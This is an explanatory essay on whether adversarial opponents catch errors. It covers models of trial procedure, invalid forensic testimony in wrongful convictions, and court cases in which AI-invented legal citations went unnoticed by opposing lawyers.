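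Suppose there are five pieces of evidence, with positive scores favouring the plaintiff and negative scores the defendant: +8, −2, −3, −4 and −5. In an adversarial trial, the plaintiff shows the +8 and the defendant the −5, so the plaintiff wins by three points because of one outlier. An inquisitorial judge who averages all five gets −1.2, which favours the defendant. But when scores always fall within firm limits, the two extremes can locate the truth more precisely than the average. This comparison assumes that the adversarial court hears only the extremes and that the inquisitorial judge is completely unbiased.

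*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a trial in which the parties can exaggerate, but testifying and exaggerating both cost them something. At most one party testifies. If the evidence strongly favours one of them, that party testifies and exaggerates, and the judge allows for the exaggeration. If the evidence is close to what the judge already believes, neither testifies.

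Suppose a judge expects to award damages of $100,000, the true loss is $103,000, and testifying costs $5,000. The plaintiff stays silent because testifying would gain at most $3,000. The defendant stays silent because revealing the true figure would raise the award. The judge's small error therefore goes uncorrected. If the true loss were $160,000, it would be worth the plaintiff's while to testify. This result depends on the cost of testimony and on the assumption that the parties know the true figure. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the judge chooses whether to hear neither party, one or both. Either procedure can be better, depending on the conditions.

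For criminal cases, Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that an adversarial system always delivers a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. They nevertheless conclude that an inquisitorial system may be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas a defendant's own wealth limits the search in an adversarial system. In the checking model, this means that someone may be unable to afford a check that is well worth its cost to them.

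### Cross-examination in place of investigation

After a witness testifies in a common-law trial, the opposing lawyer may cross-examine them with questions meant to weaken the testimony. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) shows that cross-examination can make decisions worse, because a lawyer who can discredit evidence has less reason to investigate it.

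In their model, the plaintiff has to prove the case. The evidence is either a suggestive item alone or a suggestive item plus a decisive one, and finding out which takes a costly search that may fail. Nobody can forge evidence, but a plaintiff who finds a helpful suggestive item and a damaging decisive one will show only the helpful item. The defendant can respond by finding the decisive item, or by asking questions that make the plaintiff seem to be hiding something.

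Those questions contest the plaintiff's evidence without verifying it. In the main version of the model, a defence lawyer asks them even after searching and learning that nothing is missing, so the objection is unfounded. A referee for the journal pointed out that this would be unethical and possibly illegal. Fluet and Lanzi also analysed a version with honest lawyers and reached the same conclusions.

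The safeguard they study is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks follow-up questions to repair the damage. One numerical example gives these results:

| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's search succeeds | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Defendant's search succeeds | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Questioning discredits an honest plaintiff | – | 44.0% | 4.8% |
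| Questioning exposes a plaintiff who withheld evidence | – | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Judge decides correctly | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. With cross-examination alone, the defendant searches for evidence much less, because questioning the plaintiff is an easier way to win. The plaintiff also searches less, since finding good evidence is less likely to win the case. If both had kept searching as much, cross-examination would have led to fewer wrong decisions for the plaintiff and more for the defendant, with the same overall error rate, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from the reduced searching.

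Redirect examination exposes fewer dishonest plaintiffs than cross-examination alone, but it restores the credibility of so many honest ones that accuracy rises slightly above the level with no questioning. It helps less in a second example, where questioning more easily makes any witness look dishonest. There the judge is right 71.7% of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect, compared with 76.8% with no questioning.

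In this model, cross-examination followed by redirect gives the same result as neutral questioning by the judge, provided the judge can ask the same questions. The parties' questioning therefore needs either a reply or a neutral examiner. The model assumes that questioning can never fully reveal whether a party withheld evidence, that withholding evidence carries no penalty, and that the judge weighs every answer with perfect logic. Real judges and juries probably reason less well, so misleading questions could do more harm in practice than in the model.

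### What real courts can show

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the legal historian John Langbein argued that American civil courts should learn from German ones. German lawyers suggest lines of inquiry and comment on the results, but the judge can start with whichever issue might settle the case soonest. That way nobody has to investigate points that turn out not to matter. The court also normally picks the expert. In the United States each side hires its own, and Langbein reported that trial lawyers called them "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune. Fluet and Lanzi quote him as calling Wigmore's praise of cross-examination "nothing more than an article of faith".

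Langbein had a strong point about experts, since a witness whom neither side pays has less reason to slant an opinion. But a neutral expert can still be wrong. Kenneth Moses was formally the court's expert when he confirmed the false fingerprint match in the Mayfield case.

Ronald Allen and colleagues replied to Langbein in 1988, calling in their subtitle for "more details and fewer generalities". They stressed how hard it is to compare the efficiency, accuracy or fairness of the two systems. Researchers have trouble measuring how a reform changes the performance of even one country's courts. Almost twenty years later, Zywicki asked whether the extra money spent on adversarial trials more often uncovers the truth or obscures it, and answered, "We have no idea". He thought defenders of the adversarial system should have to show that it is more accurate, since it almost certainly costs more.

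No study measures how often each kind of system reaches the wrong result. Block and colleagues could measure accuracy because they had decided in advance which party was right. Someone studying real trials has to establish the truth independently of the verdict, and exonerations reveal only the errors that somebody later uncovered. The two systems also try different cases. Where trials are expensive, more disputes settle beforehand, so a simple comparison of verdicts would partly reflect differences in which cases reach court.

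Individual cases show that a judge-led inquiry can miss an error. In an article for The Law Association of New Zealand, the barrister Leslie Thomas argued that having a judge supervise the investigation doesn't guarantee justice, and that both systems can produce miscarriages of justice. A well-known example comes from the Netherlands, where judges actively help establish the facts and can appoint experts themselves.

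Lucia de Berk, a nurse in The Hague, came under suspicion in 2001 after a baby died at the children's hospital where she worked. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. An expert had calculated that the chance of her being on duty at so many deaths and emergencies by coincidence was one in 342 million. He had worked out a probability for each of three wards and multiplied them, which makes almost anyone who has worked on enough wards look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary probability of one half on each of 20 wards would get a combined figure of about one in a million.

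On appeal, statisticians for the defence attacked the calculation. The appeal court wrote in 2004 that its verdict did not rest on a probability calculation, and raised the number of murders to seven. It relied heavily on medical evidence that de Berk had poisoned the baby with digoxin, a heart drug. Once it accepted that claim, it required less proof for the other deaths. The defence was right that the calculation was wrong, but the conviction survived because the judges accepted the digoxin claim, which was also mistaken.

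Metta de Noo, a doctor, and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, re-examined the evidence. In a 2006 book, Derksen argued that the hospital had drawn up its list of suspicious incidents after it began to suspect de Berk, and that her presence had influenced which incidents it counted. The courts had started from that list. A new medical review then concluded that the baby could have died naturally. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008. In 2010, the prosecution asked for an acquittal, and a court cleared de Berk of all the killings.

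## Forensic testimony that defence lawyers left unchallenged

The defence at Lucia de Berk's appeal attacked the false calculation, but in many American trials of innocent people, nobody challenged the invalid forensic testimony. For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA tests later cleared. Garrett is a law professor, and Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which uses DNA testing to free wrongly convicted people. In 82 of the trials (60%), prosecution analysts gave invalid testimony. The 72 analysts who did so came from 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few rogue experts can't explain the result.

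Garrett and Neufeld call testimony invalid if its conclusion misstated the empirical data or had no data to support it. They asked whether the results supported what the jury heard, not whether the laboratory method was reliable, whether the analyst had botched the test, or whether the analyst knew the testimony was wrong.

In 48 trials, an analyst presented evidence that proved nothing as evidence of guilt, which was the most common problem. In 23, an analyst explained away a result that pointed to innocence. Some analysts got the arithmetic wrong. In Perry Mitchell's trial, 35% of people had the blood characteristics of the man who left the semen, but the analyst halved the figure to 17.5%, apparently to leave out women. These characteristics are equally common in both sexes, so the right figure for men was still 35%. In Jimmy Ray Bromgard's trial, an analyst put the chance that two hairs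 came from someone else at one in 10,000, but had no data to support this figure.

An opponent who knew the field could have caught many of these errors just by listening, without repeating any laboratory work.

### The Dotson case

In 1979 an Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape, and he was sentenced to 25 to 50 years in prison. The prosecution's analyst had tested a swab from the victim and testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood. About 11% of white people have type B blood.

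The swab held a mixture of semen and the victim's fluids, which the blood-group tests of the time couldn't separate. The victim was also type B, so her fluids could account for all the type B substances in the sample. The man could have had any blood type, because his would not show up if the sample contained too little semen. According to Garrett and Neufeld, the analyst should have told the jury that 100% of men could have been the source.

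The jury instead heard a figure of 11%, which implied that the test had ruled out 89% of men. A match shared by only 11% of men would multiply the odds that Dotson was the source by about nine (1/0.11), but the test result, read correctly, should not have changed those odds.

The analyst never told the jury the victim's blood type, though one question in cross-examination might have revealed it. The laboratory had also found a blood type that neither Dotson nor the victim had, and the analyst skipped the control test that could have shown whether contamination explained it.

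Dotson's accuser later said she had invented the rape to hide consensual sex with her boyfriend. In 1988 DNA testing excluded Dotson, but not the boyfriend, as the source of the semen. A court vacated the conviction in 1989, making Dotson the first person in the United States to be cleared by DNA testing after a conviction.

Dotson might have been convicted even if the forensic testimony had been correct, since the victim had identified him as her attacker. Garrett and Neufeld make no claim about how much the invalid testimony contributed to any of the convictions. In most of the trials, the prosecution had other evidence too, often an eyewitness.

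### Why the defence seldom checked

Garrett and Neufeld report, without giving a count, that defence lawyers "rarely" cross-examined analysts about the invalid part of their testimony. Only 19 of the trials had a defence expert. All 19 experts gave proper testimony, and they often pointed out flaws in what the prosecution's analysts had said.

Lack of money was one reason so few defendants had forensic experts. Most states didn't routinely pay for experts for defendants who couldn't afford them, and courts often refused requests for funds. The prosecution, meanwhile, could rely on police laboratories, where most of its analysts worked. Garrett and Neufeld call the defence in a typical criminal case "an unarmed adversary". A 2021 Duke Law summary of Garrett's later work describes much the same situation decades after most of these trials, with forensic evidence going unchallenged by "under-resourced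 defense teams".

Lawyers also lacked the scientific training to see what needed checking. Asking about the victim's blood type is easy, but a lawyer has to know that it matters. In the earlier checking model, the cost of a check (c) was tiny, but its chance of finding the error (d) was close to zero. Paying an expert would have raised d. Some lawyers could have hired an expert but didn't know how. A draft on expert testimony from the Department of Justice (2014) cites *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), in which the U.S. Supreme Court found a lawyer ineffective for failing to understand how to retain one.

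Trust in the laboratory made a challenge look pointless. When Edward Honaker asked for a new trial, the judge refused and told him, "You couldn't get around the scientific evidence", which was a hair comparison. Judges could also misread the science. In Willie Davidson's trial, held without a jury, the judge reasoned that 42% of people shared a blood characteristic with both Davidson and the sample. But as in Dotson's case, the victim's own fluids could have produced the result, so the test hadn't ruled out any man.

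Sometimes the defence had nothing to check because it hadn't seen the evidence. Garrett and Neufeld know of 13 trials in which analysts concealed forensic evidence or analysis. *Zombie Forensics*, an article in Criminal Legal News, describes a newer example from the trial of a woman named Logan. A prosecution witness had analysed her emergency call for signs of guilt, and nobody had told her lawyer. The witness brought up the analysis during cross-examination, and the surprised lawyer didn't challenge it. Block and colleagues found the same problem in the laboratory, where an opponent with no clue to a hidden fact did badly.

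### What happened when someone objected

When defence lawyers did object, judges seldom helped. Before Glen Woodall's conviction in West Virginia, his lawyers asked the judge to exclude a chart by the analyst Fred Zain because it contained the same halving error as in Mitchell's trial. Anyone could have confirmed the error from a reference book, but the judge replied, "That's in dispute", and left the matter to the jury.

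Zain also testified against Gerald Davis, whose defence had an expert. Blood-group tests had excluded Davis as the source of the semen, but Zain testified that bacteria could have caused a false reading. The expert, who received $100, called it an "absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not from Davis. The jury convicted Davis anyway. West Virginia's highest court upheld the verdict because the scientific evidence didn't "conclusively demonstrate" his innocence.

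Some challenges worked, usually years later. At Stephen Linscott's trial in Illinois, a defence expert rejected the use of probabilities in hair comparison, but the prosecutor told the jury that the expert had endorsed it. An appeals court called this a "calculated, rank misrepresentation" and reversed the conviction in 1987. The state's supreme court agreed in 1991 that Linscott should get a new trial, but on the narrower ground that the prosecutor had misstated the blood evidence.

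Curtis McCarty's case in Oklahoma shows that even a successful challenge to forensic testimony could fail to prevent a second conviction. His expert corrected the blood statistics of the prosecution's analyst, Joyce Gilchrist, and an appeals court reversed his 1986 conviction partly because of her testimony. A second jury convicted him in 1989 after Gilchrist testified again. Courts threw out that conviction in 2005, after it emerged that she had altered and fabricated laboratory reports. DNA testing cleared McCarty in 2007, after he had spent 22 years in prison.

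These cases can't show how often challenges succeed, because Garrett and Neufeld studied only people who were convicted and later exonerated by DNA. All 19 defendants with experts had therefore been convicted. If a defence expert exposes an error and the jury acquits, the defendant never enters the sample.

### How far the findings extend

The sample is unusual in other ways. Sexual assault was the crime in 93% of the trials, because it leaves biological evidence that a laboratory can test for DNA years later. Most of the trials took place in the 1980s, and DNA testing has since replaced the blood-group tests. Garrett and Neufeld say their data can't show how common invalid testimony was elsewhere or is today.

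In 30 transcripts of similar trials from the same period in Missouri, Texas and Virginia, where no DNA test had cleared the defendant, 19 (63%) contained invalid testimony, some of it from the same analysts. The sample is small, but it suggests that invalid testimony was common in such trials. Most of those defendants were probably guilty, and nobody has much reason to look for a false statistic that helped convict a guilty person.

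*Forensic Testimony Archaeology* (Morgan, 2023), a much larger study prepared with U.S. Department of Justice funding, examined all 732 exonerations that a national registry had linked to false or misleading forensic evidence, including 129 guilty pleas that relied on field drug tests. It found an error related to forensic evidence in 622 cases. A defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge had mishandled the evidence in 516 cases, and in 46 of those the mishandling was the only problem with the evidence.

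Inadequate defence was the most common of these failures. In 210 cases, the defence did not arrange an independent review that might have mattered, and in 82 it failed to present forensic evidence that pointed to innocence. Morgan calls the imbalance an "adversarial deficit" but didn't study whether lack of money or something else caused it. His counts of missed checks are rough because he coded the cases himself from public records, often without a transcript, and experts reviewed only some of the cases.

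Morgan disputes how Garrett and Neufeld judged blood-group testimony, the largest category in their study. Garrett and Neufeld followed Edward Blake, the scientist who did the DNA testing in Dotson's case, who held that a result matching the victim's own type gives no information about the man unless the laboratory has measured enough semen in the sample. Morgan argues that most laboratories of the time considered it enough to see sperm under a microscope. By that standard, some of the testimony that Garrett and Neufeld called invalid was acceptable. But Morgan's standard still requires an analyst to address the victim's contribution, which the analyst in Dotson's trial failed to do. Morgan also found testimony errors in 90 of the 204 blood-group examinations in his own, larger set.

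A second laboratory isn't always an independent check, as one of Morgan's cases shows. A jury convicted Patricia Stallings in 1991 after her child died and two laboratories reported lethal levels of ethylene glycol, the poison in antifreeze. The child had in fact died of a rare genetic disorder. Both laboratories had used a form of gas chromatography, which identifies a substance by how long it takes to pass through the instrument. A substance produced by the disorder takes about as long as ethylene glycol, so both laboratories could make the same mistake.

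Her lawyer knew the child might have had the disorder but sought no independent review, because he thought there was no evidence of the disorder. After the trial William Sly, whose own laboratory had made one of the two mistakes, added ethylene glycol to a sample of the child's blood. If the blood had already contained the poison, the existing peak on the chart would have grown. Instead a double peak appeared, so the original substance was something else.

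### Whether a defence expert changes the verdict

Researchers can't tell whether better defence helps without comparing wrongful convictions with cases that ended well. Jon Gould and colleagues made this comparison using "near misses", in which an innocent defendant escaped conviction. The National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* lists a weak defence and misinterpreted forensic evidence among ten factors that distinguished the wrongful convictions from the near misses. The researchers call them factors rather than causes because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

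An experiment can get closer to cause and effect. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults who were eligible for jury service a mock robbery trial. Some heard no fingerprint evidence, some heard only a prosecution fingerprint expert, and the rest also heard one of three defence experts. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the research centre that funded the study, gives these results:

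| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert explains that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong | 58% |
| Defence expert compared the prints and found the quality too poor to decide | 38% |
| Defence expert compared the prints and ruled out the defendant | 32% |

The prosecution expert's testimony raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A defence expert who contested the method in general lowered it by 18 points, about a third of that increase. A defence expert who had examined the actual print lowered it by 38 or 44 points, depending on the expert's conclusion. Jurors who worried more about freeing the guilty than convicting the innocent were harder to persuade, except when the defence expert ruled the defendant out.

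An expert who verifies the evidence therefore helps a defendant considerably more than one who only contests the prosecution's findings. But the experiment measured only how well experts persuaded jurors, so a mistaken defence expert might have done just as well. In real cases, a defence expert may also confirm the prosecution's error, as Kenneth Moses did in the Mayfield case.

A lawyer can also ask the judge to examine a method before the jury hears about it. In a New Jersey burglary case, French Lee's lawyers tried to keep out fingerprint evidence, citing two national reports that questioned its reliability. The trial judge denied the request without holding a hearing. On appeal, the defence's *Supplemental Respondent Brief* (2025) argued that no New Jersey court had ever inquired into the reliability of fingerprint evidence. The prosecution replied in its *State's Combined Response to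 Amicus Briefs* (2026) that courts across the country had long accepted the evidence and that a hearing would be "costly and time-consuming". If the defence was right about New Jersey, courts throughout the state had been accepting fingerprint evidence because earlier courts had, without any of them checking its reliability.

The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the defence in June 2026. The justices held unanimously that a century of judicial acceptance of fingerprint evidence does not excuse a trial judge from assessing its reliability when a defendant raises a substantive challenge (Ankney, *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*). They appointed a special adjudicator to hold the hearing that the trial judge had refused, but did not overturn Lee's conviction (Mealey's, *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court*,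 2026).

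## Invented court cases that opposing lawyers did not notice

A defence lawyer may lack the money for an expert or the training to spot a flawed forensic claim, but checking whether a court case exists requires neither. Lawyers in common-law countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation states where the decision was published. For example, "34 Cal.3d 926" means page 926 of volume 34 in the third series of California's official reports. Anyone can turn to that page to see whether the cited case is there, or check on a free website in minutes.

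The opposing lawyer also gains by checking, because exposing an invented case removes the support for an argument and gives the judge reason to doubt the rest of the brief. In the checking model, the check takes almost no effort and will almost certainly find the error. A lawyer who misses it has probably not checked, so invented cases are an unusually clear test of whether opposing lawyers verify citations.

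Lawyers may misjudge how likely a citation is to be false. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, writing on LawNext, says that they could once assume fairly safely that an opponent's cases existed, even if some didn't support the argument. That is no longer safe because ChatGPT and similar systems sometimes hallucinate, or make up, a case complete with a name, a court and a date. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI in legal research, cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall with newer models. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o.

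### An airline that looked the cases up

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the treaty on international air travel. His lawyers responded on March 1 by citing a series of court decisions, some of which appeared to show that a bankruptcy could pause the deadline.

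Avianca's lawyers tried to find the decisions. In a five-page reply filed two weeks later, which Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes, they wrote that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law". The few cases they found didn't support Mata's argument. They listed seven missing decisions by name and citation. They put the names in quotation marks and wrote that Mata had cited no "existing authority" on the main points, but they never said outright that anyone had invented the decisions.

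The judge then searched for the cases, could not find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different man about an overbooked flight. Its citation leads to an unrelated case, and the clerk of the court named in the decision confirmed that it was not genuine.

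Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, admitted that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He had assumed "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere". His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after reading it only for style, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. The fine was $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings kept by the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin.

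Adversarial checking worked here much as its defenders say it should. Avianca had a lot to gain from checking the citations, because without the invented cases Mata had little answer to a motion that would end the suit. Avianca's lawyers verified the citations before contesting them, and the judge could repeat the check without relying on their word.

### Two invented cases in a dispute over a dog

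In a California dispute over a dog, the opposing lawyer did not notice that two cases were invented and wrote them into a court order. The California Court of Appeal describes how this happened in *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026).

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022 with a judgment that didn't mention pets. Two years later, Torres asked for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free and sent Torres's lawyer a letter refusing. The letter relied on *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) and *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995), which supposedly required courts to consider the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved.

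The page cited for *Twigg* belongs to a criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. The real *Teegarden* is a 1986 case about financial support for a husband with lupus. Munoz later explained that *Twigg* came from a Reddit article on pet custody that a friend had sent her, written by a blogger named Sassafras Patterdale. Bonar said the family had read the article aloud at dinner.

Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a statement to the court. Torres filed a reply disputing her version of events, but his side did not check *Twigg* or question it.

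After a hearing in September 2024, a court commissioner acting as judge denied Torres's request and told his lawyer to draft the order, as trial courts often do. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as the law on pet custody, and the commissioner approved it. Nobody recorded the hearing, so it is unclear whether the commissioner had mentioned the cases there or the lawyer had taken them from Bonar's papers. Either way, the lawyer could have caught the error by looking up the two citations before submitting the draft.

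Torres appealed, and in August 2025 the appeal court dismissed the case because he hadn't filed an opening brief. His first request to revive it didn't mention the false citations, and Bonar cited both cases again in opposing it. Torres's side first called them "invented case law" in his second request, about a year after the hearing.

Bonar responded with the unfounded objection described earlier, blaming her opponent's research. She also gave two more citations and an exact decision date for *Twigg*, all of which were false and none of which appeared in the Reddit article. At oral argument she conceded that some of the false information might have come from AI tools. She had no paid subscription to a legal database at the time.

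Bonar finally admitted that *Twigg* didn't exist when she was ordered to produce a copy. She said she had assumed that citations in the trial court's official record "had already been vetted". But that record consisted of her own client's statement and an order that her opponent had drafted. Bonar had introduced the cases herself, and then took the court's approval as evidence that they were real. The Daily Journal calls this process citation laundering.

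The appeal judges agreed with Torres that a court abuses its discretion if it relies on fictional cases in any important way. But they upheld the order, holding that Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had written the order and never objected to the citations. They also fined Bonar $5,000. The lawyer in *H.C. v. Contreras*, by contrast, objected straight away and won a reversal.

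The invented cases may not have determined who kept the dog. The order also included a finding that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra because he hadn't visited in the past year, and the appeal judges thought real law might have led to the same result. They rejected his other argument, about the proper test for pet custody, because he hadn't supplied a record of the hearing.

### Opponents who expected to win

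A lawyer who expects to win anyway may see little point in checking the other side's citations. This probably helps to explain why the defendants' lawyers did not notice the fabricated quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an appeal over unpaid wages and commissions. Sylvia Noland had lost in the trial court, which granted the defendants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, then filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from court cases. The California Court of Appeal found that 21 of them were fabricated.

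Most of the cases were real, which made the errors somewhat harder to spot than in *Mata*. A lawyer who looked up *Schimmel v. Levin*, for example, would have found a real decision. But Mostafavi's brief quoted it as saying that a party can't repeat a motion for summary judgment on the same issues, even if the court rejected the first one for procedural reasons. That was exactly the question in the appeal. The real *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, so anyone who read the decision to answer the argument would have noticed the error.

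The defendants' lawyers answered Noland's arguments without noticing the fabrications, and seem to have learned of them only when the judges ordered Mostafavi to explain them. The defendants still won the appeal. They hardly needed to expose the quotations, because a real California Supreme Court decision, *Le Francois v. Goel*, directly contradicted Noland's main argument.

Mostafavi's own attempt at checking failed too. He wrote first drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and then checked the results for errors with other AI tools, which *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) identifies as Claude, Gemini and Grok. He filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. Mixon, an attorney who works for the appeal court but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the tools had no way to detect that properly formatted citations were false. If so, none of them verified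 the quotations against the actual decisions. One lawyer's experience doesn't show how often different AI models share an error, and a tool connected to a legal database could have looked the cases up.

In a Minnesota case, Morgan Wright was in a long-running dispute with Nuvola, a company seeking to enforce a judgment against her. Her lawyer, Frederic Knaak, used AI to draft a motion to send the dispute to arbitration. He said he had given the program real cases from his own research, but he didn't check which cases it put in the brief. The judge, Laurie Miller, discovered the invented cases while looking up the key decisions after the hearing.

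Miller asked Nuvola's lawyer, John Braun, why he hadn't noticed. According to the Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board* (2025), Braun replied that he hadn't thought he needed to check because he believed he had the winning argument. Braun did have the winning argument. Miller ruled that the arbitration agreement didn't cover the dispute, and Wright paid the judgment.

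Braun's client lost little from his failure to check, and may have saved some legal fees. The judge had to check instead. This is a gap in the theory of adversarial checking, because a party has reason to expose only those errors in the other side's case that might make it lose. The rest can stay in the record and mislead the judge or a later reader unless someone else finds them.

### Invented cases on both sides

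In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases, and neither side reported the other. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the Mississippi city over legal fees. In November 2025 the city asked for summary judgment in a brief that cited one invented case, and a separate brief challenging Withers's expenses cited three more. Withers's opposition to summary judgment cited two others.

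The judge, Sharion Aycock, could not find the six cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) summoned all four lawyers to a hearing and told them to bring two copies of each case they had cited. They admitted that AI had produced the citations and that nobody had checked them. The court's *Sanctions Order* (2026), issued on June 8, gives each lawyer's explanation:

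| Lawyer | Role | Explanation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Williams | Wrote the city's briefs | Relied on AI research software without checking the results | $3,500 fine and a two-year ban from the court |
| Kathleen Wilson | Wrote Withers's opposition | Drafted it with an AI program called First Drafts and said she didn't know that AI could invent cases | $2,500 fine, a two-year ban from the court and a course on AI and legal ethics |
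| Mark McClinton | Local lawyer for the city | Had let Williams add his signature to filings he hadn't read | $1,000 fine |
| Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway | Local lawyer for Withers | Discussed the drafts with Wilson but didn't check the citations | $1,000 fine |

Aycock also removed all four from the case and referred them for professional discipline. Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a court removed every lawyer on both sides for such an error.

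The two lawyers who had used AI fared worst because Aycock found that they had acted in bad faith. Williams had ignored her firm's policy, which required lawyers to verify what the software produced. She had also told the court that the software was designed for the places where the firm usually practised, and Mississippi wasn't one of them. Aycock didn't believe Wilson's claim of ignorance. In March 2026, two months after apologizing at the hearing, Wilson filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

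The clients suffered too. Aycock couldn't rule on summary judgment with the briefs in that state, cancelled the March trial, and gave Withers and the city 60 days to find new lawyers.

Both sides in *Withers* made the same kind of mistake, but they didn't have a shared blind spot as this reference uses the term. The lawyers had used different AI tools, and their invented cases had nothing in common. Either side could have caught the other's with an ordinary search. After Aycock's order, Ridgeway arranged a review of every citation in Withers's filings, which found further misstatements of the law and a fake quotation. She could have checked the citations all along. Lawyers who don't check their own citations, where the duty to check is clearest, are unlikely to check their opponent's.

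*Creditors Adjustment Bureau v. All Season Power*, a federal case in California, looks more like a failure by both sides to check, because both cited the same non-existent case. Volokh (2026), in *Perhaps Due to the Asynchronous Thelma and Louise, Neither Side Requests Sanctions*, reproduces the key part of the February 2026 ruling. The plaintiff's brief contained the invented case and three invented quotations from real cases, and the defendant's reply then cited the invented case too. The plaintiff's lawyer later came forward to tell the court that the citations were false, and blamed research that had relied on AI.

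The defendant almost certainly copied the invented case from the plaintiff's brief without checking it. The case appeared in the brief that the defendant was answering, and the defendant's lawyer told the court that the error "was not related to any AI usage" on the defence side. The magistrate judge, Stephanie Christensen, accepted this and wrote that the defence had "merely followed Plaintiff's counsel over the cliff". Nobody seems to have tested the lawyer's statement, but copying is a simpler explanation than coincidence. The episode is therefore not the good evidence of a shared blind spot that it would be if each side's AI tool had independently produced the same fiction.

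Neither side asked for sanctions, perhaps because both had made the error, as Christensen suggested. Each side would have had less to gain by complaining about a false claim it had repeated itself.

### Who finds invented cases

The number of known cases has risen quickly. An early description of Charlotin's database on beSpacific counted 121 cases. The New York Times reported 509 documented cases in early November 2025, as the Hennepin County judge noted in the *Nuvola* order. Lowering the Bar found 1,598 in the database in June 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Some of these matters involve orders written by judges.

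None of these totals shows how often the opponent found the invented cases. Charlotin's database has columns for the party that used AI, the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not for who detected the error. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases from the database drew on findings by opposing lawyers, the court, or both, and its total doesn't separate them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes find them, but it gives no numbers.

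Counting the cases in this section wouldn't show how often lawyers miss an opponent's invented citations. Legal commentators drew attention to several of these cases because the opposing lawyers had missed the fake citations, and routine catches attract less interest.

Even a complete count of the database would have a selection problem. Charlotin explains that it covers court decisions about invented material, not the "necessarily wider" universe of false citations. If the opponent and the judge both miss an invented case, no decision mentions it and the database omits it. The database also omits some successful checks, because a lawyer who spots a false citation and phones the other side may get a corrected brief without any ruling. It could therefore overstate or understate how careful opponents are.

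A researcher could measure how often opposing lawyers detect invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If, hypothetically, 10,000 filings contained 50 invented cases and opponents had pointed out 20 of them, the detection rate would be 40%. The sample would have to include filings that nobody had questioned, because those contain the missed errors.

It is also hard to tell why the totals have grown. More lawyers and people representing themselves are using AI to write filings, but judges have also become more suspicious and may be catching errors they would have missed in 2023.

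### Penalties for the lawyer who missed them

Courts have started to pressure lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's invented cases. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks this trend, told the ABA Journal that judges' language has grown stronger since *Noland* (*More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*).

The appeal judges in *Noland* fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court, and found the appeal frivolous. The defendants asked the court to make Noland pay their legal fees. The judges refused, noting that the defendants "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations". Ambrogi thought this might be the first ruling to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's invented cases. The attorney Joe Stephens called detection a form of "financial self-defense" in Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025).

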